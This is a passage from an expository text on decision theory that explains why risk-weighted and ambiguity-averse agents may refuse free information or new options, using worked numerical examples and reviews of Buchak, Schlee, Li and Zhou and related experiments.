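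Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent judges each bet by the lowest chance of winning that is compatible with what she knows, so she gives "yellow or black" 2/3 and "yellow or red" 1/3. If she learned that the ball wasn't yellow, she would switch to "yellow or red", because red would have at least a 1/3 chance and black might have none. If she learned that it was yellow, both bets would win. Either way, she would end up with the same result as if she had chosen "yellow or red", the bet she now likes less, so she refuses to be told.

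### Agents who like risk

Caution alone doesn't produce these refusals, although the agent in Allais's lotteries is certainly cautious. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser gives 0 a utility of 0, 1,000 a utility of 10 and 2,000 a utility of only 10.5. She is so wary of gambling with money that she prefers L1 to L2, by an expected utility of 10 to 9.95. If she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven, she still prefers the sure thing, by 10 to about 9.55, so she has no reason to avoid the information. An agent who looks only at the worst outcome is as cautious as possible, and she has no reason to avoid it either.

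Agents who like risk, on the other hand, do sometimes refuse. Let r(p) = √p. This function lies above the probability, so the chance of an improvement counts for more than its probability, and an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth about 7.1. Offer this agent a choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 2 with probability 2 per cent, 1 with probability 90 per cent and 0 with probability 8 per cent. She values the gamble at

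√0.92 × 1 + √0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.96 + 0.14 = 1.10

and takes it. An expected-utility maximiser would value it at 0.94 and prefer the sure 1.

Before choosing, she can find out whether the gamble will pay 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that it won't. If it will, both options give her 1. If it won't, the gamble has a 20 per cent chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing, so she would value it at √0.2 × 2 ≈ 0.89 and take the sure 1 instead. She would therefore end up with 1 whatever she learned. Without the information, she values the gamble at 1.10, so she refuses the information and would pay up to about 0.10 to avoid it.

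This case reverses the lottery ticket example. The 90 per cent chance of getting 1 again separates the best outcome from the worst, but because √p is steepest near 0, the best outcome now gains from the separation. Its weight is 0.14, seven times its probability, while the worst outcome's weight is 0.04, half its probability. Without the middle outcome, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55, and the gamble is no longer attractive. This agent therefore fears that the news would make her more timid than she now wants to be, whereas the cautious agent fears that it would make her bolder. In both cases the weights shift when some outcomes drop out of the ranking, which can happen whether r(p) is above or below p.

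### The risk of being misled

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, gives an explanation that makes the refusals seem less strange. Even true information can mislead, as it did the agent who learned that it wasn't raining and went out into the wind. An agent deciding whether to look must weigh this risk against the chance that the information will lead her to a better choice. For expected-utility maximisers the benefits always equal or outweigh the risk, but Buchak holds that for other agents they sometimes don't.

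If the ticket holder learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven, she will switch to L2. She will then get 0 instead of 1,000 if she holds ticket 1, but gain 1,000 if she holds any of tickets 2–11. Looking therefore carries a 1 per cent risk of losing 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 1,000, an expected gain of 90. But the loss would leave her with the worst outcome in the lottery, which she weights heavily, and the gain would give her the best, which she weights lightly. She values the risk at −19.9 and the chance at +10, so she would pay 9.9 to avoid looking.

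Buchak has in mind agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes, but the same analysis applies to the agent with r(p) = √p. There is a 2 per cent chance that the information misleads her into giving up a gamble that would have paid 2, and an 8 per cent chance that it saves her from getting 0. The expected gain from looking is 0.06, but she refuses because she gives more than three times as much weight to the chance of missing the top prize as to the chance of avoiding 0.

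In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak (2012) applies the idea to everyday trust. Someone is deciding whether to tell a friend a secret. Telling is worth 10 if the friend keeps it and 0 if the friend doesn't, and saying nothing is worth 1. She could first ask a third party about the friend's character. Buchak argues that a risk-avoidant agent should decide without asking, even if asking is free, when she is already confident in her friend and a bad report would be inconclusive. A good report would then add little, and there is a real possibility that a bad one would put her off a friend who would have kept the secret.

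Suppose that r(p) = p² and that she is 90 per cent sure of her friend, so that telling is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The third party gives a bad report on 70 per cent of gossips, but also on one trustworthy person in thirty. She therefore has a 10 per cent chance of hearing a bad report, which would lower her confidence to 30 per cent. Telling would then be worth 0.3² × 10 = 0.9, less than the 1 she gets from saying nothing, so she would keep the secret. If she asks, then, she has an 87 per cent chance of 10, a 10 per cent chance of 1 and a 3 per cent chance of 0. This gamble is worth 0.97² × 1 + 0.87² × 9 ≈ 7.75, less than the 8.1 from telling her friend without asking.

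Her reason for refusing differs from the ticket holder's in one respect. The ticket holder turns down information that would raise her expected utility. Here, acting on a bad report by staying silent would lower it, because it brings a 3 per cent risk of losing 9 and only a 7 per cent chance of gaining 1. An expected-utility maximiser wouldn't mind hearing a bad report, because she would still tell the secret, which would be worth 3 to her against 1 for silence. At 90 per cent confidence, the REU agent also wants to tell the secret whatever the third party says, but she can foresee that a bad report would make her stay silent, which she now thinks is too cautious.

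For Buchak, having faith in someone means being willing to act on that faith without first looking for more evidence. Under expected utility theory, it is rational to strictly prefer not to look only if looking has some downside, for example because a friend can talk only today. Buchak concludes that if risk-avoidant preferences are also rational, faith can be rational even when the evidence is free.

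## Which information is refused, and what it is worth

A risk-weighted agent refuses some free information and accepts the rest. We can find the dividing line with a small bet that pays +1 or −1 at even odds, where declining pays 0. Before deciding, the agent can take a free test that reports whether she would win. The report is correct with probability q, whether she would win or lose.

With r(p) = p², she values the bet without the test at −1 + 1/4 × 2 = −0.5, so she declines it. She also declines after a bad report. After a good report she has a chance q of winning and values the bet at −1 + 2q², which is above 0 only if q is above √½, about 0.707. A less reliable test can't change what she does, so it is worth nothing to her.

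If q is above 0.707, taking the test means betting after a good report and declining after a bad one. She then gets +1 with probability q/2, 0 with probability 1/2 and −1 with probability (1 − q)/2. Her chance of getting at least 0 is (1 + q)/2, so the test is worth

((1 + q)/2)² + (q/2)² − 1

An expected-utility maximiser bets after a good report whenever q is above 1/2, and values the test at q − 0.5.

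| Reliability q | Does the REU agent bet after a good report? | Value of the test under REU | Value under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | No | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | Yes | −0.094 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | Yes | −0.030 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | Yes | +0.036 | 0.35 |
| 1 | Yes | +0.25 | 0.50 |

The REU agent refuses every test with a reliability between 0.707 and 0.823. Such a test is reliable enough to change what she does, but it leaves too much risk that her new choice will turn out badly.

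The value drops suddenly at the lower threshold. A test with reliability just below 0.707 is worth 0, but she would pay nearly 0.15 to avoid one just above it, the most she would pay to avoid any test of this bet. At that reliability, a good report leaves her barely willing to bet, with a weight of 1/2 on winning and 1/2 on losing. Before she hears the report, she gives the plan of betting only if it is good a weight of 0.27 on the loss and only 0.125 on the win. The half chance of getting 0 ranks between the loss and the win, as the 89 tickets did in Allais's lotteries.

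These numbers fit well with Buchak's comparison of the risk of misleading evidence with the gains from other evidence. At q = 0.75, taking the test gives the agent a 12.5 per cent chance of making a losing bet and a 37.5 per cent chance of making a winning one. She gives the loss a weight of 0.234 and the gain a weight of 0.141, so she refuses the test. At q = 0.85 the weights are 0.144 and 0.181, and she accepts it. Only a false good report can hurt her, because she would have declined the bet without the test, whereas only a false bad report harmed the woman with a secret to tell.

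This second kind of harm arises in the betting example if winning pays 4 instead of 1. The agent would then bet without any test, and she refuses tests with a reliability between 0.553 and 0.717 because after a bad report she would decline a bet she otherwise takes. An expected-utility maximiser would still bet after a bad report from any of those tests. With the original prize and the more cautious r(p) = p³, the refused range is 0.794 to 0.930, which is wider and higher than in the original example.

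### Why perfect information is safe

The agent wants a perfect test in all of these variants. Schlee showed in 1990 that an agent who follows Quiggin's anticipated utility theory never refuses perfect information. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (Schlee 1991) proves a more general result for agents whose preferences are continuous and depend only on outcomes and their probabilities, provided that how much they like a prize doesn't depend on the gamble it came from. Such an agent never refuses perfect information if and only if she respects a weak form of dominance, which means she finds one gamble at least as good as another whenever its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world.

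An agent who learns the true state before choosing picks the option with the best outcome in that state. So whatever the state, she does at least as well as she would have by choosing in ignorance. By dominance, she must value learning the state before choosing at least as highly as choosing in ignorance. This proof does not require averaging over possible answers, which is the step in Good's proof that fails under REU.

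For the converse, suppose an agent violates dominance by preferring gamble A to gamble B even though B's outcome is at least as good in every state. If she must choose between them without information, she takes A. With perfect information she would get B's outcome, or one just as good, in every state, so she prefers not to know.

A defect of the rule that transforms the probability of each outcome separately is that it can lead an agent to refuse free information. With φ(p) = p², for example, she prefers a sure 9.9 to a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and 9.9 on tails. If she could see the coin before choosing, she would get 10 on heads and 9.9 on tails. She refuses to look because this is the same gamble as the coin flip, which she ranks below the sure 9.9.

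The same agent can pay to avoid partial information and pay to get perfect information. The ticket holder with r(p) = p² would pay up to 9.9 not to learn whether her ticket was one of the first eleven. But if she could learn the exact number, she would take L1 with ticket 1 and L2 with tickets 2–11, and get 1,000 with any other ticket. She values that prospect at 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 1,010, so she would pay up to 10 to learn the number.

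Information is perfect in Schlee's sense only if it reveals what every option would yield, and even a completely reliable answer may not do that. Suppose the bet of +1 or −1 depends on a coin that lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, and the agent thinks the two biases are equally likely. If she could learn for certain which kind of coin it was, she would be in the same position as someone with a 75 per cent reliable test, and she would pay up to 0.094 not to find out.

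Schlee thinks his theorem partly answers the complaint that Wakker's result raises against alternatives to expected utility. It does narrow the complaint, since any difference in kind between expected utility and the alternatives must come from imperfect information. But most of the information people can get before a decision is imperfect, so it is unclear how much this helps the alternatives.

The agent also has no reason to refuse free information when a decision has only two prizes and r is always increasing. If every option leads to either a win or a loss, and the values of winning and losing are fixed, an option's REU is the value of losing plus r(chance of winning) times the difference between the two values. The agent therefore ranks options by their chance of winning alone, as an expected-utility maximiser does, and by Good's theorem looking at free information never lowers that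 chance. So when probabilities are known, refusal is possible only with at least three outcomes, such as the win, the loss and the 0 in the betting example.

### When more information is worth less

Blackwell's ordering fails in the same example. Reversing one in ten of the 75 per cent test's reports at random lowers its reliability to 70 per cent but raises its value from −0.094 to 0. The agent would therefore pay to have the reports scrambled, even though this makes the test less informative by Blackwell's standard.

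Larger samples raise the same problem. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, introduce Blackwell's theorem with the example of a manager who doesn't know whether 10 or 20 per cent of the population like a new product. The manager never prefers a smaller sample to a larger one, because he can ignore the extra answers. A sophisticated REU agent can't count on ignoring them. Suppose she can take several tests of the original bet and receives all the reports together. Each test is right 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent.

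| Number of tests | When the REU agent bets | Value under REU | Value under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Both reports are good | −0.028 | 0.20 |
| 3 | All three reports are good | +0.003 | 0.284 |
| 4 | At least three reports are good | +0.024 | 0.284 |

She has no objection to one test and would welcome three or four, but she would pay to avoid having exactly two. Two good reports make her 84 per cent confident, which is enough for her to bet despite a sizeable risk of loss. With three tests, she bets only if all three reports are good, which makes her 93 per cent confident. Her overall chance of losing is then 1.4 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent with two tests.

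Hilton showed in 1990 that Blackwell's theorem can fail under Mark Machina's generalisation of expected utility theory, which drops the independence axiom. In *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations*, Safra and Sulganik (1995) describe conditions under which information keeps its value, and show that for many types of added information some decision maker will reject it. This result concerns the whole class of possible preferences, so it rules out a general ranking on which everyone agrees but doesn't establish how often any one agent would refuse information.

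Part of the ranking still holds for agents who depart from expected utility in a different way. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, report a 2022 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra about agents who use expected utility at each stage of a decision but don't treat a gamble over gambles as equivalent to the single gamble it amounts to. Karni and Safra restore the match between informativeness and value for these agents by modifying the notion of value. The REU agent in the examples does treat the two kinds of gamble as equivalent, since she judges the whole plan by its outcome profile.

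### An agent who averages the worst half

For some risk functions, the refused range extends up to a perfect test. This happens to the agent who values a gamble at the average of its worst half, so her r(p) is 2p − 1 for p above 1/2. After a good report she values the bet at −1 + 2(2q − 1) = 4q − 3, so she bets if q is above 0.75.

Before the test, the plan of betting after a good report looks worse to her. She wins with a probability of at most 1/2, so all the wins fall in the better half of the outcomes, which she ignores. The worse half consists of all the losses and enough 0s to fill the rest, so its average is q − 1, which is negative for every q below 1. She therefore refuses every test with q between 0.75 and 1, and is indifferent to a perfect test. This is consistent with Schlee's theorem, which guarantees only that perfect information is never worse than no information.

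A more cautious agent may refuse fewer tests. An agent who averages only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, as a bank might, bets after a good report only if q is above 0.975. She refuses every imperfect test above that threshold, which is a narrower range than before. An agent who considers only the worst possible outcome refuses none, because no imperfect test would persuade her to bet.

### When the probabilities are unknown

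Ellsberg's bettors preferred to know the odds, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion. The rules that represent this preference can also recommend refusing free information, and philosophers face the same problem when they allow beliefs to be imprecise. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) describe a conflict between two plausible claims, that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence before a decision and that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs or desires.

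*Information and capacities* examines the problem for Choquet expected utility, with agents who choose which event to bet on. With known probabilities and an increasing r, an agent making such a choice could never refuse information, because there are only two prizes. But the weights that a Choquet agent attaches to events need not come from probabilities, so an event that looks like the better bet beforehand can look like the worse one after she learns something. This happened to the bettor who refused to hear whether Ellsberg's ball was yellow.

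The paper identifies a condition, called separative monotonicity, that the weights must satisfy if information is never to have negative value. The condition is weaker than the sure-thing principle. Necessity and possibility measures, two special kinds of weighting, satisfy it, and some rules for updating them keep the value of information positive. The paper also attributes negative values to an inadequate formula for measuring what information is worth, and proposes a weaker test, that a betting strategy should not be statistically dominated. But standard ways of updating belief functions, another kind of weighting, fail even this test.

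Li and Zhou have the most general positive result. They show that, under mild technical conditions, Blackwell's theorem holds for a broad class of ambiguity-averse preferences, including the rule on which an agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. Two of their assumptions matter a great deal. The ambiguity concerns only the state of the world, so the agent knows how reliable each signal is, and she can commit in advance to any plan for responding to the signals.

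One half of the theorem, that a more informative experiment is at least as valuable as a less informative one, is easy to prove if the agent can commit to a plan. The more informative experiment lets her carry out every plan that the less informative one allows, so her best plan can't be worse. Li and Zhou point out that this half doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion, and the same reasoning applies to REU. If the agent in the betting example could commit to declining even after a good report, no free test would be worth less than 0 to her.

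The converse, that a more valuable experiment must be more informative, requires aversion to ambiguity. Li and Zhou illustrate this with an extreme optimist who regards every probability as possible and judges each plan by its best case. She assigns every experiment the same value, the highest payoff on offer, so we can't tell from her valuations which experiment is more informative.

Without commitment, the result does not hold in general. Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2011 that a sophisticated ambiguity-averse agent may reject free information. Li and Zhou note an exception for agents whose sets of probabilities are rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of possible probabilities for the signals with possible beliefs about the world given each signal, which keeps the agent's later preferences consistent with her plans.

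Rectangularity can conflict with what the bettor knows. In Ellsberg's urn, she knows only that a third of the balls are red. Suppose she will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" could be as low as 1/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" could also be as low as 1/3. A rectangular set has to allow both at once, which would give red a probability of only 1/9. To be sure of welcoming the news, she would therefore have to give up her knowledge that the probability of red is 1/3.

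Eichberger and Pasichnichenko drop the assumption that the agent knows how reliable her signals are. In one example, there are two urns of ten balls. Urn I has six green balls, three blue ones and one that could be either colour. Urn II has two green, five blue and three that could be either. The agent wins a prize worth 1 if she identifies the true urn, and she can see the colour of one ball from it before guessing. She is ambiguity-averse, and would value her guess at only 1/4 if she had no information at all about which urn was the true one. In the example, she values her guess at 1/2 without seeing a ball, and the draw raises this to about 0.6.

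They then add ten balls whose colours and urns are completely unknown, and find that a sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent rejects the draw. By their formulas, this happens when she values a guess made in total ignorance at less than about 0.22. She rejects the draw because of how she updates. Before the draw, a third of her evidence gives no indication of which urn is the true one. Afterwards, under the cautious updating rule they use, that share rises to about 60 per cent. Under the Dempster–Shafer rule, by which every ball of unknown colour counts as having the colour drawn, an agent who was neutral about the ambiguity of the signal itself would accept the draw. This kind of refusal therefore depends heavily on the updating rule, whereas the REU agent refuses even though she updates by ordinary conditional probability.

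### What people pay for information

Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, proposes an experiment to measure what people would pay for information that could help them decide, but reports no results. Each participant would bet on the colour of a ball from one of three bags, each holding 100 balls. A correct bet pays €15 and a wrong one €5. The first bag has 50 blue balls and 50 red ones. In the second, every number of blue balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. For the third, participants can't work out how likely each composition is.

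For the second and third bags, participants would also consider betting after seeing a sample of 1, 5, 20, 50 or 200 draws, with each ball put back before the next draw. They would choose between each bet and ten sure amounts, and the amount at which they switch would measure the bet's value to them. The value of the information would be the bet's value with a sample minus its value without one. Each participant would make 130 choices in all, one of which would determine the payment.

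This design could measure how much people value information, but it couldn't detect the refusals that REU predicts. It has only two prizes, so an REU agent who works out the odds would welcome every sample from the second bag. Participants would also have to state in advance how many blue draws would make them bet on blue. Bricet includes this commitment because Li and Zhou's theorem requires it, but it removes the conflict between plans and later preferences that leads an agent to refuse information.

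An REU agent might pay more than an expected-utility maximiser in this experiment. Suppose each euro is worth one unit of utility to both. A single draw from the second bag raises their chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.67. The bet's value then rises from €10 to €11.70 for the expected-utility maximiser, a gain of €1.70, and from €7.50 to €9.49 for an REU agent with r(p) = p², a gain of €1.99. Knowing the bag's exact composition would be worth about €2.50 to the expected-utility maximiser and €3.20 to the REU agent. Paying a high price for information is therefore not evidence against rank-dependence.

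Bricet also reviews earlier experiments, which show no simple pattern. Stefan Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser found in 2013 that people passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn and chose one with known odds, even when learning would have removed the ambiguity completely. Mitchell Hoffman found in 2016 that people demanded little information because they were overconfident about what they already knew. We don't need to assume an aversion to information to explain either finding, since people may fail to see what they could learn or think they already know it.

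In *Paying For Confidence*, Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter offered participants information about a bet for a fee of $0.50, $2 or $4, and found that people would pay for information that couldn't affect their decision. Under Good's theorem, such information is worth nothing. Eliaz and Schotter caution that participants in earlier studies of this kind may not have realised the information was useless.

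Sandro Ambuehl and Shengwu Li reported in 2018 that people respond too little to improvements in information quality but strongly prefer information that removes all uncertainty. An REU agent also values the last step to certainty highly. In the betting example, improving a nearly perfect test is worth about one and a half times as much to her as to an expected-utility maximiser. But r can't explain the preference Ambuehl and Li found if the bet pays only the best prize or nothing. They measured the value of information by asking what chance of that prize, with nothing otherwise, people found as good as betting with the information, so r affects both sides equally and cancels out.

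The experiments that come closest to finding refusals concern ambiguity. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite a 2023 experiment by Christopher Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most ambiguity-averse participants valued information negatively. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, obtained a different result. Their participants bet on an urn with known odds and received a message about it, and a draw from an Ellsberg urn determined whether the message was true. On common models, such a message replaces known odds with unknown ones, so ambiguity-averse people should value the bet less after receiving it. The ambiguity-averse participants didn't change their valuations, while those who liked ambiguity raised theirs substantially. Both experiments test attitudes to unknown probabilities, so they don't show whether people who know the odds would refuse information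 because of how they weight ranks.

In an experiment closer to the test-and-bet example, Rodenburg gave participants a choice between two options and let them buy an imperfect signal or see one for free before deciding. Their choices moved towards the optimum over time when they had no signal, but those who saw one strayed further from it. Some gave the signal too much weight, and some showed a bias towards the status quo. Rodenburg's benchmark was a risk-neutral agent who updates correctly and maximises expected utility, so a departure from it could reflect either a mistake in updating or an unusual attitude to risk.

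A direct test of rank-dependence would need at least three outcomes, known probabilities and a choice that participants make only after seeing the signal. The bet of +1 or −1 with the option to decline would work if participants first say whether they want the test and some of the tests are about 75 per cent reliable. In 2018 Bricet found no empirical evidence on what people pay for informative signals even when all the probabilities can be calculated.

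## When a new ability is worth less than nothing

The agent who would pay to avoid a 75 per cent reliable test could instead take the test and give up the option to bet, since the test harms her only because a good report would lead her to bet. The ability to bet can therefore harm her too, where an ability is broadly anything that adds an option, makes success more likely or improves an outcome. Some free abilities can hurt an REU agent and others can't, even though she can always leave them unused. The difference depends mostly on whether she will learn something before she uses them.

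### Options in a choice made now

Suppose the agent makes a single immediate choice and gains a new option. Each option's REU doesn't depend on the other options, so adding one can't lower the highest REU available. The new option is worth the amount by which its REU exceeds the previous highest, or nothing if it doesn't exceed it. For example, with r(p) = p², an agent who can have a sure 2 values a coin flip between 10 and 0 at 2.5, so she gains 0.5 when that flip is added. Adding a flip between 7 and 0 instead would gain her nothing, because she values it at 1.75.

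Any rule that values options one at a time has this feature. Some theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible. For these, Ye relies on the weaker condition that a permissible option must remain permissible when other options are removed from the list. Most rivals of expected utility theory meet this condition, including Quiggin's theory and cumulative prospect theory. Ye names regret theory, which David Bell proposed in 1982, as an exception. In that theory, an option's value depends on what the agent could have had instead, so a new option can change her ranking of the old ones.

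A new option does not make the REU agent worse off, even if she dislikes it, because she doesn't have to use it. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure 2.5 and the flip between 10 and 0, and someone gives her a second coin to choose between them. If she uses it, she has a quarter chance of 10, a half chance of 2.5 and a quarter chance of 0, which is worth only 9/16 × 2.5 + 1/16 × 7.5 ≈ 1.88. She can ignore the coin and take either original option, which is worth 2.5. Doody observes in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that when r is strictly convex, deciding by coin flip often has a lower REU than taking one of the options.

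### Options for use after learning something

A later option is different because the agent can't count on leaving it unused. The earlier example had an even bet of +1 or −1 and a test that is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent may or may not have the test, and she may or may not be able to bet.

| | She can't bet | She can bet |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 under both rules | 0 under both rules |
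| 75 per cent test | 0 under both rules | +0.25 under expected utility, −0.094 under REU |

The bet on its own is worth 0 to both agents, because its expected utility is 0 and the REU agent would decline it. The test on its own is also worth 0, because without the bet there is nothing to decide. Together they are worth 0.25 to the expected-utility maximiser, but the REU agent would rather have neither, or just one of them, than both.

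Earlier she had the bet and refused the test. Now suppose the report will arrive whatever she does, and someone offers her, for free, the right to bet. She turns it down because accepting would lower the value of her position from 0 to −0.094. If she already has the right, she would pay up to 0.094 for a device that removes it, such as a lock on her betting account.

The lock has to be hard for her to open, because after a good report she would value the bet at 0.125 and would pay up to that much to open the lock. If opening it cost 0.05, she would pay and then bet. At the start, she would value that prospect at −0.113, so a lock that is cheap to open is worse than no lock.

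These figures are applications of Buchak's formula, not published results, but the pattern behind them is well known. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes it for agents who, like Ellsberg's bettors, are averse to unknown probabilities. On his account, such an agent refuses information because she is trading its value against the value of commitment, not because she dislikes information as such. He points out that a plan such as "don't bet, whatever the report" amounts to a decision with every other option removed. Preferring the plan doesn't remove those options, so the agent may be unable to carry it out. He adds that non-expected-utility theories face a similar conflict when probabilities are known.

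His distinction splits the −0.094 into two parts. If the REU agent could bind herself to any plan, the test would be worth 0 to her, because her best plan is to ignore it. If the test is coming anyway, the power to bind herself is worth 0.094. An 85 per cent test would be worth 0.036 to her if she could bind herself, because her best plan from the start would be to bet after a good report. The power to bind herself would then be worth 0, because she will want to follow that plan when the time comes.

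A new option can be harmful even if it is safe. The woman in the secret example is 90 per cent sure that her friend will keep the secret. If she must hear a report on the friend's character and then tell the secret whether the report is good or bad, her prospect is worth 8.1. If she may also stay silent, she will do so after a bad report, and her prospect falls to 7.75. The option of staying silent is therefore worth −0.35 to her. An expected-utility maximiser would tell the secret even after a bad report, and so would value the option at 0.

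Sometimes a new option helps by replacing a harmful one. Suppose the agent with the 75 per cent test and the original bet can also choose a milder bet, with a gain of 0.5 if she wins and a loss of 0.25 if she doesn't. After a good report she takes the milder bet, which she values at 0.17, over the original, which she values at 0.125. After a bad report she declines both. Before she sees the report, her prospect is now worth +0.012 instead of −0.094, so adding the milder bet is worth about 0.105 to her. An expected-utility maximiser in the same position gains nothing from the addition, because after a good report she values the original bet at 0.5 and the milder one at only 0.31.

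A later option can harm the agent only if what she learns first is informative but incomplete. If she will learn nothing, choosing later is no different from choosing now, and an extra option can't make her worse off. If she will learn exactly what every option would yield, Schlee's dominance argument covers new options too, since they can't lower the best outcome available in each state. A later option also can't harm her if she foresees that she will never take it, because it then doesn't change her outcome in any state.

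### Better odds and better outcomes

Many abilities improve an existing course of action without adding a new option. Suppose an agent has settled on an action that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a new ability would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points. An expected-utility maximiser values this increase at 0.10 whatever the initial chance of success, but an REU agent's valuation depends on that initial chance.

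| Chance of success | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| From 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| From 0.90 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Every entry is positive because r is increasing. The cautious agent in the third column values removing the last tenth of the risk nineteen times as much as raising the chance of success from zero to a small one. The risk-seeking agent in the fourth column has the opposite priorities.

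Improvements to outcomes follow the same pattern. Suppose a farmer's worst and best harvests each come one year in ten. Irrigation would add one unit to the worst harvest, and a new seed would add one unit to the best. Under expected utility theory, each is worth 0.1. With r(p) = p², the worst harvest has a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the best a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, so the farmer would need 19 extra units in the best year to make up for losing one in the worst.

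More generally, with r(p) = p², an outcome gets more weight than its probability whenever the chance of doing strictly better, plus half the outcome's own probability, exceeds 1/2. Roughly, these are the outcomes in the worse half of the distribution. Abilities that protect against bad results, such as irrigation, are therefore worth more to this agent than to an expected-utility maximiser, and abilities that enlarge rare successes are worth less.

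The weights of 0.19 and 0.01 apply only while the ranking of years by harvest stays the same. Suppose the three possible harvests are 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and irrigation would raise the harvest in the driest years from 0 to 12. The first five units have a weight of 0.19 each. After that the driest years are no longer the worst, so the next five units have a weight of 0.03 each and the last two 0.01 each. The total value is 1.12, slightly less than the 1.2 irrigation would be worth to an expected-utility maximiser. A protective ability that turns the worst case into the best can therefore lose the extra value that risk weighting would otherwise give it.

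These valuations also assume that the improvement doesn't change what the agent does later. If it does, even a better outcome can make her worse off. Suppose she will receive a 70 per cent reliable test of the bet that pays +1 or −1. She declines whatever the test reports, so her prospect is worth 0. Now someone raises the prize from 1 to 1.1 and leaves everything else alone. After a good report she would value the bet at −1 + 0.49 × 2.1 ≈ 0.03, so she would take it. Judged from the start, her prospect is then worth

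−1 + 0.85² × 1 + 0.35² × 1.1 ≈ −0.143

and she would pay to keep the prize at 1. An expected-utility maximiser already bets after a good report, so for her the larger prize is a gain of 0.035. The REU agent would object to any prize between about 1.04 and 2.27. A smaller increase wouldn't tempt her to bet, and a larger one would repay the risk. Like the farmer's trade-offs, this example comes directly from the formula and not from the literature.

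### Information as an ability

Information can count as an ability because it gives an agent more plans to choose from. In *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) describe an investor choosing between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor just before a presidential election. If she had to decide now, she would have two plans. Because she can wait for the result, she has four: two in which she builds the same project whoever wins, and two in which she builds the wind farm if one party wins and the reactor if the other does.

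Counting plans in this way doesn't always separate better information from worse. Ye considers someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who can consult either a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time or one that is right 80 per cent. She has the same four instructions to choose from with either forecast, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it". To tell the forecasts apart, Ye describes a plan by what the agent ends up doing in each state of the world. If she follows the better forecast, she carries the umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones.

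She can't carry the umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and only 10 per cent of dry ones if she has the 80 per cent forecast. Suppose she takes it with probability x after a forecast of rain and y after a forecast of no rain. She would need 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.9 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.1, which gives x = 7/6, and a probability can't be more than 1. But she can use the 90 per cent forecast to get the same results as the 80 per cent one. If she takes the umbrella with probability 7/8 after a forecast of rain and 1/8 otherwise, she carries it on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. With the 90 per cent forecast, she can therefore follow every plan that she could with the 80 per cent forecast, and some others.

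Ye proves that this holds in general. One experiment is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, exactly when it makes all the same plans available in every decision problem, and additional plans in some. Ye credits Blackwell with the first proof of a similar principle and takes the simpler method from a 2018 paper by de Oliveira.

One direction holds because an agent with the better report can add the noise herself. For the other direction, suppose that every plan available with experiment B is also available with experiment A, and consider a decision with one action for each possible result of B. With B, the agent can plan to pick the action that matches the result. By assumption, she can also respond to A's results in a way that leads to the same actions with the same probabilities in every state. That response gives a way to produce B's results by adding noise to A's.

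Which forecast is more informative depends on the question. Ye notes that the agent learns more about the weather from the 90 per cent forecast but less about what the other forecaster will predict.

More information adds plans to an agent's list without removing any. Ye explains that this guarantees she will be no worse off only if she judges plans by the same standard before and after she learns. Suppose she can choose between plans a and b, and more information would add plan c. She now ranks c above b and b above a. If the information would reverse her ranking, she would end up with a. Without it she could have had b, which she now prefers to a, so she is better off with the shorter list.

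An expected-utility maximiser's valuations also change as she learns, but the plan she favoured beforehand still prescribes one of the best actions in the states that her evidence leaves open. The REU agent's earlier plan can prescribe an action in those states that she no longer favours. Before the 75 per cent test, for example, her favourite plan is never to bet, but after a good report she favours betting. Ye restores the value of information for agents who are certain to keep to the plan that was best at the start.

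An REU agent without that certainty would pay to have one 70 per cent test instead of two, even though every plan available with one test is also available with two.

### Flexibility, temptation and commitment

Economists have studied the value of having options since the 1970s, mostly without reference to rank-dependence. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent who chooses among sets of options now and will pick one option from her set later. She always finds a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and she may strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone. Someone booking a restaurant for next week might prefer a menu with fish and steak to a menu with only one of them, even though she will eat only one dish. Kreps proves that such an agent behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

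On this explanation, extra options are insurance and never do harm. The REU agent, by contrast, may know exactly how much she will value every outcome. Her utilities and risk function stay the same, and only the probabilities change.

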